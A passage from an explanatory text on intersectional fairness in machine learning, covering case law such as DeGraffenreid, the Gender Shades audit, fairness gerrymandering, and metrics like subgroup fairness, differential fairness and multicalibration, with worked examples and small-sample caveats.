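Both mechanisms appear in real data, though less neatly. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, examined a model that predicted which law graduates would pass the bar exam. The false negative rate, here the share of successful candidates whom the model expected to fail, was lower for women (0.6%) than for men (1.7%). But it was higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%). Black women were probably only about 7% of the successful women,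 so they hardly affected the women's average. A comparison by race did show a gap, with 2.6% for nonwhite candidates and 1.0% for white ones, so only the sex comparison was misleading. Black men had the highest rate, at 6.5%.

In hiring software, the harm that separate tests miss sometimes falls on Black men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which leading language models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. With an OpenAI model and a hiring cutoff of 80 out of 100, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to reach the cutoff than comparable white men, while Black women were 1.7 points more likely and white women 1.4 points more likely. In a pool with equal numbers of all four groups, Black women's advantage would slightly outweigh Black men's disadvantage, and Black candidates as a whole would trail white candidates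 by only about half a point. These gaps are small, and none would come close to breaking the four-fifths rule.

Results like this vary between models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found no consistent direction of bias across the résumé-screening systems it compared. One version of Google's Gemini penalised only Black men when it rated candidates for a human resources job, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons.

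In *DeGraffenreid*, General Motors' hiring of white women hid the harm to Black women in a similar way. This was closer to dilution than to compensation, since GM had hardly favoured white women over men. But the judge rejected the claim simply because GM had hired some women before 1964, without calculating an average. Comparing selection rates would have been a tougher test, because every Black woman GM turned away would have lowered the women's rate at least slightly. GM might well have failed it, since it kept nearly all women off the assembly line until 1970.

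### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, constructed the extreme case. They imagined a population divided equally by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each subgroup, it gives these results:

| | Men | Women | Rate by race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 |
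| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Rate by sex | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

The classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man, yet its impact ratio is a perfect 1.00 for both sex and race. Error rates can also hide this pattern. If half the people in each subgroup deserve to be accepted, the false positive rate is 0.50 for men, women, Black people and white people.

Kearns and colleagues use the term fairness gerrymandering for a system that passes a fairness test on each attribute but fails badly on combinations of them. The name comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They apply it to accidental cases as well as deliberate ones, and they found similar violations when they used standard machine learning methods on real datasets.

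The example depends on the four subgroups being the same size. In the pool of 1,000 applicants, the same classifier would accept 20% of men and 80% of women, an obvious disparity. But a program could still reject every Black woman in that pool while selecting men and women, and Black and white applicants, at equal rates. If it selected all 100 Black men, no Black women, 150 of the 400 white men and 250 of the 400 white women, the selection rate would be 0.50 for each of those four groups: men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The 25-point gap in favor of white women would offset the 100-point gap in favor of Black men because there are four times as many white applicants.

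### *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports the best-known measurements of how AI systems perform on intersectional subgroups. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces in photographs as male or female.

Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with a high proportion of women in parliament. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set.

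They sorted the faces by skin type because people within one racial category can look very different and the categories vary between countries. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They assigned gender based on names, titles and appearance, and used only two labels because the products did.

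The products had these error rates, in percent:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
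| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of a product's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. But the figures add up to the overall totals only if they are the share of each group's faces that the product misclassified.)

None of these products would have passed separate tests, because the gaps between women and men, and between darker and lighter skin, were already large. This was therefore not a case of fairness gerrymandering. The subgroup figures showed where the errors were concentrated. Face++'s 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people hid a large difference between women and men. It misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women but was at least as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men.

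Average error rates also depend on the make-up of the benchmark. If Microsoft's product had the same four subgroup error rates on a benchmark with IJB-A's subgroup proportions, its overall error rate would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and its error rate for women would be 5.1% instead of 10.7%. The error rate for darker-skinned women would be the same, but they would make up a smaller share of the faces and so affect the averages less.

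Photo quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap, even if the African portraits were worse. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might be correlated with facial features or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) summarises later experiments by Muthukumar and colleagues, which found that skin type alone had a minimal effect and that face shape and make-up probably mattered more.

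*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, which assigns a label to one photograph. People often misreport it as a test of face recognition, which compares two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. Kong, for example, describes the products as face recognition algorithms that failed to recognise about three in ten Black women, and a *New York Times* headline said that facial recognition was accurate "if You're a White Guy". But a program that mistakes a woman for a man could still match her correctly to her passport photo.

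Qiu and colleagues found that a photograph with the wrong gender label was generally less likely to produce a false match with a different person. But people whose photographs had a mixture of right and wrong labels were more likely to go unrecognised when a system compared two pictures of them. A large US government evaluation of face recognition found lower accuracy for women and for African Americans. The *Gender Shades* percentages measure errors in gender classification, so they are not estimates of those disparities. They are also not error rates for Black women in general, many of whom have lighter skin than most of the African politicians in the sample.

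### What vendors and later audits did

The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three had released new versions by the following summer. In August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women on the same portraits was about 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which were not part of the original audit, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests publicity made a difference, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier versions. The three originally audited companies also improved their overall accuracy, so they did not have to make their products worse for other people.

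It is less clear how far the improvement extended beyond these photographs. When Qiu and colleagues ran Microsoft's and Amazon's products on the parliamentary portraits, the error rates for darker-skinned women were only 4.1% and 3.3%. But they warned that vendors might have used the portraits in training. A classifier they trained without the portraits had an error rate of 19.6%. They also tested all three on a large set of mugshot-style photographs labelled by race. Each did worst on African American women, with error rates of 3.7% for Microsoft, 7.1% for Amazon and 17.2% for their own classifier.

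The results for Face++ are a stronger reason for doubt. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested gender prediction on a new set of faces. Every system was less accurate for women than for men, and less accurate for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North. Among faces from the Global South, the accuracy gap between men and women was 10% for Microsoft and 38.51% for Face++. The photographs and groups differ from those used in 2018, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it is hard to argue that Face++ had solved the problem.

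Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that from June 2022 new customers could no longer use its face service to infer gender, and that existing customers had until June 2023 to stop. It said that features for predicting sensitive attributes could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept them for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Microsoft's objections concerned how customers might use gender classification, so equal error rates for the four subgroups would not have answered them.

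*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) traces much of the remaining disparity in gender classification to face datasets that contain too many young, lighter-skinned men, and reports that changing the training data significantly narrowed the gaps across combinations of age, race and gender.

### Where courts and metrics differ

The comparison with Crenshaw's cases holds up fairly well so far, because looking at race and sex separately can miss what happens to Black women. But a court can refuse to hear a claim, while a metric is only a calculation that an auditor can add to. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* knew that the plaintiffs were Black women and held that they could not sue as such, so they could not get round the ruling by presenting their evidence differently. An auditor who has calculated selection rates for women and for Black applicants can also calculate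 one for Black women, which takes a few minutes if each applicant's race and sex are in the same record.

A rejected applicant, however, may be unable to calculate the rate for Black women. She rarely has the employer's data, and she cannot work out that rate if the employer publishes only separate figures for race and sex. Her position is more like that of the *DeGraffenreid* plaintiffs. The obstacle is the employer's decision about what to calculate and publish, which the employer could change without a new theory of fairness.

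The legal and statistical failures also have different causes. In Crenshaw's account, courts treated white women as the typical victims of sexism and Black men as the typical victims of racism, whereas averages depend on how many people are in each subgroup. If four fifths of the women at a company were Black, the women's average would mostly reflect how Black women were treated, and it would hide harm to white women instead. A judge hearing a case against that company could still see white women as the typical victims of sexism. Averaging can hide harm to any subgroup, including white men in the example from Kearns and colleagues. It therefore cannot explain why the harm so often fell on Black women, which was a large part of what Crenshaw wanted to explain.

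*Moore* fits the analogy worst. The court did look at Black women separately, but it would not let Moore use the wider statistics. An auditor who responded to *DeGraffenreid* by replacing the separate tests with a single table of subgroups would risk repeating the *Moore* court's mistake.

Suppose the program in the example selected 50% of men and 39% of women, regardless of race. Among the 200 Black applicants, a gap at least that large between the sexes would arise by chance about 12% of the time, which most courts would consider weak evidence. Among all 1,000 applicants, it would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. A Black woman who applied would have a much stronger case with the figures for all women than with those for Black women alone.

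An auditor can easily solve this by calculating both sets of figures, but Moore needed the court's permission to use the wider ones. She also wanted to represent other women and Black employees, and selection rates could not have given her the right to do that.

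## Fairness metrics for combinations of attributes

An auditor who has calculated a selection rate for every intersectional subgroup still has to decide whether the differences are too large. Two races and two sexes produce four subgroups and six pairs to compare, while ten attributes of two values each produce 1,024 subgroups and more than 500,000 pairs. Computer scientists have proposed several metrics that reduce these comparisons to a single number or requirement.

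The program that screened 1,000 applicants is a useful test case for these metrics. It selected 50% of the white men, 50% of the white women, 60% of the Black men and 25% of the Black women, for an overall selection rate of 48.5%.

### Worst-case comparison

Ghosh and colleagues proposed the simplest metric. The auditor chooses a statistic m, such as the selection rate or the false negative rate, calculates it for every intersectional subgroup, and divides the lowest value by the highest:

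worst-case ratio = min m(G) ÷ max m(G)

A worst-case ratio of 1 means that the statistic is the same for every subgroup. For the screening program, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.60 = 0.42. When the statistic is the selection rate, the worst-case ratio is the impact ratio of the subgroup with the lowest rate, so the auditor can apply the four-fifths threshold to it. If the ratio is at least 0.8, no subgroup's selection rate is less than four fifths of any other's.

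Ghosh and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Their ratio follows this principle only loosely because, as with statistical parity, the program could improve its score just by rejecting more Black men. The ratio also depends on only two subgroups, so white applicants' selection rate could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.60 without affecting it.

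The method works for many kinds of system. If there are more than two outcomes, the auditor calculates a ratio for each and reports the lowest. For a ranked list, such as search results, the statistic can be a subgroup's share of the top places divided by its share of all candidates. If the system produces a continuous score, the auditor compares the score distributions of every pair of subgroups and reports the largest difference.

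However, the result can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. In the bar exam data, the false negative rate was 0.24% for Asian women and 6.5% for Black men, so the worst-case ratio was 0.036, far below the 0.8 needed to pass a four-fifths test. But the auditor could instead compare true positive rates, the shares of successful candidates whom the model correctly predicted would pass. These were 99.8% and 93.5%, a ratio of 0.94, which passes. Both ratios describe the same mistakes, but ratios exaggerate differences between rare events and shrink differences between common ones, so an auditor should probably report the rates as well.

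### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues compare each group with the overall average instead, and weight the gap by the group's size. For a group g, the violation is

P(g) × |P(selected) − P(selected | g)|

where P(g) is the group's share of all applicants. A program satisfies the definition if this is at most γ, a tolerance that the auditor sets, for every group in a chosen collection. In the screening example, the violation for Black women is 0.1 × 0.235 = 0.0235. It is 0.0175 for women as a whole, 0.012 for all Black applicants and 0.0115 for Black men.

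Multiplying the violation by the number of applicants gives roughly the number of decisions that would have to change. At the overall rate, the program would have selected 48.5 of the 100 Black women, but it selected 25. The difference is 23.5, which equals 0.0235 × 1,000.

A similar version for false positive rates replaces P(g) with the share of people who are in the group and should have received a negative decision, and compares the group's false positive rate with the overall rate.

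The definition must limit which groups count. If it covered every possible set of people, no imperfect program could pass, because the people the program misjudged would themselves count as a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can describe. The rule might be a conjunction, such as "Black and female and over 40", or a linear threshold, which includes everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cutoff.

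Even conjunctions soon become too numerous to check one by one. If each attribute has two values, a group's definition can include either value or leave the attribute out, so d attributes produce 3^d − 1 groups. That is 59,048 groups for ten attributes and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair group is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in machine learning theory. The problem is to find a simple rule that predicts a set of labels better than a coin flip, if one exists, without assuming that any simple rule predicts them perfectly.

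The two problems are connected because a program that treats a group differently is easier to predict for someone who knows who is in the group. Suppose a person bets on the screening program's decisions. Betting on rejection every time wins 515 bets out of 1,000. Betting on rejection for Black women and selection for everyone else wins 535. The connection also runs in the other direction, since a rule that predicts the decisions from protected attributes identifies a group that the program treats differently. For a program that selects half of all applicants, the exact relationship is:

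- If some group has a violation of γ, then membership of that group, or of its complement, predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ.
- If a rule predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 1/2 + γ, then the group it describes, or its complement, has a violation of at least γ/2.

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions, so under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can audit every program. But people often use methods such as logistic regression to solve hard learning problems, and an auditor can use the same methods to search for groups that the program treats unfairly. If the search finds nothing, the program may still be unfair to a group that the method missed.

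To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, which they call the Learner and the Auditor. A round works as follows:

1. The Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and fairness penalties.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation.
3. If that violation exceeds γ, the Auditor puts a penalty on it, which the Learner has to take into account in later rounds.

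The game is zero-sum because the Auditor tries to maximise the total that the Learner tries to minimise. Over many rounds, their average choices approach an equilibrium in which the Learner cannot lower the total much further and no group's violation is much above γ. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers the Learner chose in those rounds, so two applicants with identical data could receive different decisions.

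One version of the game provably gets close to the most accurate fair classifier in a reasonable number of rounds, provided that both players can solve their learning problems exactly. This guarantee did not strictly apply to the experiments by Kearns and colleagues, who used linear regression instead of an exact solver and a simpler version of the game, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour.

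They tested it by predicting which of 1,994 US communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Learner could use 122 features. The Auditor could define groups by 18 of them, mostly racial shares of the population and the police force and average incomes by race. The classifiers ranged from one with an error rate of 12% and a violation of 0.025 to one with an error rate of 21% and no violation that the Auditor could find. Calling every community low-crime would give an error rate of 30%, so removing the violations eliminated about half of the improvement over that rule.

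The experiment tests the algorithm better than it tests whether the algorithm helps people in intersectional subgroups. Each record described a community rather than a person, sex was not among the protected attributes, and the results were measured on the Learner's training data.

### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected to weighting violations by group size because it gives minorities less protection. Their own metric, differential fairness, is the ratio bound that they based on the four-fifths rule. A program is ε-differentially fair if

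e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | G) ÷ P(y | G′) ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y and all subgroups G and G′. Subgroups here are full combinations of the protected attributes, such as Black women, rather than broader groups such as women.

In the screening example, the largest log ratio for selection is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.25) = 0.88, and for rejection it is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.40) = 0.63. ε is the larger of the two, 0.88. If the metric covered only selection, it would be the worst-case ratio on a logarithmic scale, since e^(−0.88) is about 0.42.

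Counting rejections as well as admissions can greatly increase the measured disparity. Foulds and colleagues give an example of a university whose admission rates range from 69% to 93% across four combinations of race and gender. The lowest ratio between two subgroups' admission rates is 0.74, only slightly below the four-fifths threshold. But the university rejects 31% of applicants in one subgroup and 7% in another, so applicants in the first are 4.5 times as likely to be rejected, and ε is ln 4.5 = 1.51.

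The definition is modeled on differential privacy, a standard for publishing results based on personal data. A differentially private result must be almost equally likely, within a factor of e^ε, whether or not the data include a particular person's record, so an outsider who sees the result learns little about that person. Differential fairness treats race, sex and the other protected attributes as the secrets, and the program's decision as the published result.

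ε also limits how much a decision can reveal about an applicant's subgroup. Suppose an outsider knows that an applicant is Black but does not know the applicant's sex. Before seeing the decision, the outsider should think a man and a woman equally likely. If the program selected the applicant, the odds become 60 to 25 in favour of a man, or 2.4 to 1, which is about e^0.88. In general, the decision can change the odds between any two subgroups by a factor of at most e^ε, provided the outsider's prior beliefs fall within the range the definition assumes.

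Foulds and colleagues also proved that if a program is ε-differentially fair for the subgroups defined by a set of attributes, it is ε-differentially fair, with the same ε, for the broader groups defined by any subset of those attributes. For example, a program with ε = 0.2 for combinations of race, sex and nationality cannot have an ε above 0.2 for sex alone, or for race and sex together.

A broader group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them, and ε for the broader groups cannot exceed ε for the subgroups. In the screening example, ε is 0.14 for sex and 0.16 for race, well below the 0.88 for the four subgroups. This guarantee does not extend to narrower groups, so a low ε calculated only for combinations of race and sex does not protect disabled Black women.

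The theorem limits the size of a gap but not its direction. In the university example, one gender has a higher admission rate within each race but a lower rate overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Even so, ε is lower for race alone (0.87) and gender alone (0.23) than for the four subgroups (1.51).

Subgroup fairness for combinations of attributes does not guarantee the same level of fairness for each attribute alone, because the metric gives smaller groups less weight. On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues measured a larger violation for gender alone (0.066) than for combinations of race and gender (0.060). An auditor using this metric therefore has to check the broad groups as well as the combinations. With five attributes of two values each, that means checking 242 groups instead of 32.

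To train a classifier, they add a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error whenever ε is above a target. They tried this on COMPAS and on Adult, a 1994 US census dataset used to predict who has a high income. On COMPAS, with a target of zero, ε fell from 0.77 to 0.18 and accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%. On Adult, ε fell from 1.65 to 0.43 and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%.

The values of ε above for Adult come from the probabilities that the model assigned to each person. The improvement was smaller for its final yes-or-no predictions, where ε fell from 2.12 to 1.60. A value of 1.60 still allows one subgroup to be about five times as likely as another to receive some outcome. On COMPAS, the improvement carried over to the final predictions, where ε fell from 0.90 to 0.21.

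Foulds and colleagues compare outcomes rather than error rates because they think differences in measured merit between groups often result from racism, sexism and poverty. An accurate prediction of students' grades, for example, may reproduce the effects of hardship. They offer two variants for people who find this assumption too strong. One subtracts the ε of the historical data from the ε of the program to measure only the inequality the program adds. The other calculates ε separately for each value of a legitimate factor, such as the department a student applied to, and reports the largest.

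### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues want a program's scores to be accurate for as many groups as possible, even if the groups then receive different decisions.

Ordinary calibration for a few large groups still allows discrimination. If people in a certain community repay their loans less often than average, a lender could save effort by giving them all the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The score would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the most reliable borrowers in the community would be unable to get loans.

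Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection C. A score is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every score v,

|v − average true probability among members of S with score v| ≤ α

with an exception for a small fraction of each group, since some scores will have too few people to check. The collection might contain every group that a conjunction of four attributes or a small decision tree can describe. The groups can overlap, and they do not have to involve protected attributes at all. If a simple rule could pick out the community's reliable borrowers, the lender could no longer give them the community's average score.

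Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call such groups computationally identifiable. They do not require accuracy on every possible group, because that would mean predicting each person's outcome perfectly. People who do better than their scores suggested may just have been lucky if no efficient procedure could have identified them in advance.

The selection rates in the screening example are not enough to calculate a value for this metric, which also needs scores and the applicants' real abilities. Suppose that the program gave a score of 0.8 to everyone it selected and 0.4 to everyone it rejected, and that 80% of the selected applicants in each subgroup are able. Here are two possibilities for the applicants it rejected:

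| | Scored 0.4 | Able, case A | Able, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 200 | 80 | 89 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 71 |
| Black men | 40 | 16 | 7 |
| Black women | 75 | 30 | 39 |

In case A, exactly 40% of the rejected applicants in every subgroup are able. The program is perfectly multicalibrated for race and sex, although it selects Black women at less than half the rate of Black men.

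Case B is an example of fairness gerrymandering in calibration. The score of 0.4 is still exactly right for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. But 52% of the Black women with that score are able, so the program underrates them by 12 percentage points. It overrates Black men by 22.5 points, since only 17.5% of those with that score are able. A test for multicalibration would detect both errors.

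The training algorithm looks for a group and a score where the predictions are wrong on average, moves those predictions towards the correct value, and repeats until it finds no error larger than α. Finding such errors is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the same problem that makes auditing for subgroup fairness difficult. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, if every group is reasonably large, there is a multicalibrated predictor that is only slightly more complex than the rules describing the groups.

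Multicalibration also need not reduce accuracy, because the algorithm can turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is no worse. This is an advantage over subgroup fairness and differential fairness, which both reduced accuracy in experiments.

The advantage depends on treating the recorded outcomes as accurate. If supervisors underrate Black women's work, a hiring score trained on their ratings can be perfectly multicalibrated and still underrate Black women. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they address only discrimination that arises when an algorithm learns from data, not bias already in the data. Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration a weaker definition of fairness from a civil rights perspective for the related reason that it concerns the reliability of predictions rather than who gets what.

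### When the metrics disagree

Case A shows that a program can be perfectly fair by multicalibration and very unfair by the other three metrics. Those three all compare selection rates, but they can disagree about which of two programs is fairer. One example is the comparison between the original program and the version that selects 50% of men and 39% of women, regardless of race:

| | Original program | Gap by sex only |
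| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case ratio (1 is best) | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Differential fairness, ε (0 is best) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Largest subgroup fairness violation (0 is best) | 0.0235 | 0.0275 |

The second program is much fairer according to the ratios but slightly less fair according to Kearns and colleagues' metric. It puts 500 women 5.5 percentage points below the overall rate, whereas the original program puts 100 Black women 23.5 points below it. The ratios measure how severe the worst disparity is, and subgroup fairness measures how many decisions it affects. An auditor using subgroup fairness with a tolerance of 0.025 would pass the original program and fail the second.

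A very small group can have almost no effect on the subgroup fairness score. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a program that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Differential fairness gives ε = ln 8 = 2.08 regardless of the minority's size. The subgroup fairness violation is 0.175 if the minority is half the population but only 0.007 if it is 1%. Kearns and colleagues weighted groups by size because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's rate.

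The choice of metric also matters in training. When Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS to satisfy subgroup fairness, the largest violation in its final predictions fell from 0.062 to 0.017, but ε fell only from 0.90 to 0.83. A developer could truthfully report that the classifier had become much fairer by one measure, even though the most unequal pair of subgroups was almost as far apart as before.

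### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly looked for better ways to measure or enforce these criteria. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) returned to the search for unfair groups. Its baseline was Kearns and colleagues' GerryFair software, which searches with linear regression and can miss the worst group.

Mixed-integer optimisation is a technique for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable is 1 if an attribute value is part of the group's description and 0 if it is not. A solver searches the possible combinations and rules out large sets of them at once. Given enough time, it can prove that no other group has a larger violation than the one it has found.

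Němeček and colleagues also proved that the subgroup fairness violation is largest for the group whose share of the selected applicants differs most from its share of the rejected applicants. In the screening example, Black women are 5% of those selected and 15% of those rejected. These percentages are probably easier to explain to an employer than a violation of 0.0235.

They looked for bias in the recorded outcomes of five datasets from the 2018 US census survey of California, using samples of 50,000 people. The datasets cover income, public health insurance, moving home, employment and travel time to work. When both methods searched for groups defined by linear thresholds, the solver consistently found notably larger violations than GerryFair did. GerryFair could therefore certify a program as fair when it is not.

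Linear thresholds can also be hard to interpret. In the travel time data, the solver's linear rule had 18 coefficients, and it was not obvious which people the rule described. When the solver was restricted to conjunctions of attributes, it returned "white women".

The same approach can train a classifier. The solver finds an accurate classifier and searches for the group with the worst violation. If that violation exceeds the limit, the solver adds a constraint for the group and repeats the process. The health insurance data had about 56 million possible conjunctions, but the solver needed constraints for only about ten of them on average. On new data, violations sometimes exceeded the limit but were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. The main drawback is speed. Němeček and colleagues mostly trained simple linear classifiers, with a time limit of four hours each, and their attempts to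 train somewhat more complex rule-based models often ran out of time.

Their method cannot easily enforce differential fairness, because the solver needs linear constraints and ratios are not linear. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use a different measure, mutual information, which can handle any number of subgroups and outcomes:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × ln[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

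Here a is a subgroup, b is a decision, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The result is zero only if the decision is statistically independent of the subgroup. It is 0.015 for the original screening program and 0.006 for the one with a gap by sex only, so the second program is fairer by this measure, as it is by the ratios. Replacing the decision with a different variable, such as whether the prediction was correct, gives other fairness criteria.

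During training, Monnier and colleagues add the mutual information to the prediction error as a penalty. On CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, they trained a model to classify hair colour and defined four subgroups by sex and by whether the person was labelled "chubby". The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.1%. On Adult, they used eight subgroups and found that a penalty for unequal accuracy hardly reduced the gaps in selection rates. It also widened some gaps in true positive rates.

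Most existing methods could not handle this many subgroups, so their only direct comparison was with a 2020 method that penalises the sum of the gaps between each subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate. Each method did better on its own measure. At one setting on the Adult dataset, the new method's mutual information was about a third of the older one's (0.012 against 0.035), but its total gap was more than six times as large (0.541 against 0.086).

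At that setting, the new method was 83% accurate and the older one was 68% accurate. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate and perfectly fair by both measures. The older method did worse than that, which suggests that the penalty was far too strong for a useful comparison.

Most of these methods also require attributes with a few distinct values, so an auditor has to divide ages into bands. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using distance covariance, which measures whether people who differ more in their protected attributes tend to receive more different predictions. Distance covariance works for continuous attributes such as age and for numerical predictions such as insurance prices, and it can detect nonlinear relationships.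 To prevent fairness gerrymandering, the paper applies it to all the protected attributes jointly and adds the result to the prediction error as a penalty.

In an illustration on COMPAS, penalising only the difference between white and non-white defendants shrank that gap, but differences remained between men and women and among the non-white groups. Penalising differences by sex and detailed ethnicity together brought the average predictions for all combinations closer together. As with the other penalties, this reduced accuracy somewhat, and the developer chooses how much accuracy to give up.

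The calculation compares every pair of people in the data, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. Doubling the data multiplied the work by eight in an earlier method that could also handle mixed attributes. Lee and colleagues' method needs the protected attributes only during training. In the European Union, where the law forbids insurers from using a customer's gender to set a price, an insurer could use gender to train a fairer pricing model and then calculate each customer's price without it.

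## Small groups and statistical uncertainty

Every metric for combinations of attributes is calculated from the rates measured for each subgroup. The screening program selected 25 of 100 Black women, but because the sample is so small, the program's long-run selection rate for Black women could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%. Most intersectional subgroups are even smaller, so auditors' estimates tend to be least precise for the people Crenshaw thought the law overlooked.

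### How quickly subgroups shrink

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so twenty produce more than a million. Many attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European illustration with 2,592 subgroups, the number that five two-valued and four three-valued attributes would produce. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four per subgroup.

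Real populations are also spread unevenly. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each subgroup of the Adult census data:

| Attributes combined | Median subgroup | Smallest subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

Intersectional subgroups can also be very small in medical data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 subgroups had fewer than 25 people.

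Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category, and New York City's rule on hiring software lets them leave out very small categories. This may hide the worst results. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risk of disease, found its largest gaps in combinations of attributes. For race combined with type of insurance, the gap averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for race alone. But the smallest subgroups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the audit did not test whether chance could explain these gaps. It did test 15 single attributes, but 12 of them had too little data to reliably detect a gap of the size observed.

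### How far off an estimate can be

Suppose an auditor measures a system's accuracy on n people from a subgroup. A standard approximation for the margin of error is

margin = 1.645 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ n)

If a model's measured accuracy for a group is 0.70, the margin of error at 90% confidence is about 0.14 with 30 people and about 0.02 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The same problem arises in court. Tommie Moore's claim about supervisor jobs failed because there were too few Black women to prove a disparity. The problem is worse for error rates such as the false negative rate, which is calculated only from the people who deserved a favourable decision.

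Metrics based on the worst-treated subgroup can also show a large gap when a system is equally accurate for every subgroup. If a system had a true accuracy of 0.70 for each of 100 separate subgroups, and accuracy was measured on 30 people from each, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 0.48 and the highest about 0.89 by chance alone. The worst-case ratio would be about 0.54, far below four fifths. Some of the large gaps in *KAISEN*'s combinations could have arisen this way.

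### The case against weighting by size

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for a solution. Minimal justice means a group should not lose protection because it is small. Under consistent conceptualisation, fairness should mean the same thing for every group, whether all women or disabled Black women over 60. Incentive compatibility means a metric should not reward developers for knowing less about a group.

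They object to subgroup fairness because it multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population. With a gap of 0.7 and a share of 0.2, the result is 0.14. (Their preprint gives .014, which is ten times too small.) Since a gap can't exceed 1, a tolerance of 0.01 exempts every group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if the system rejects all its members.

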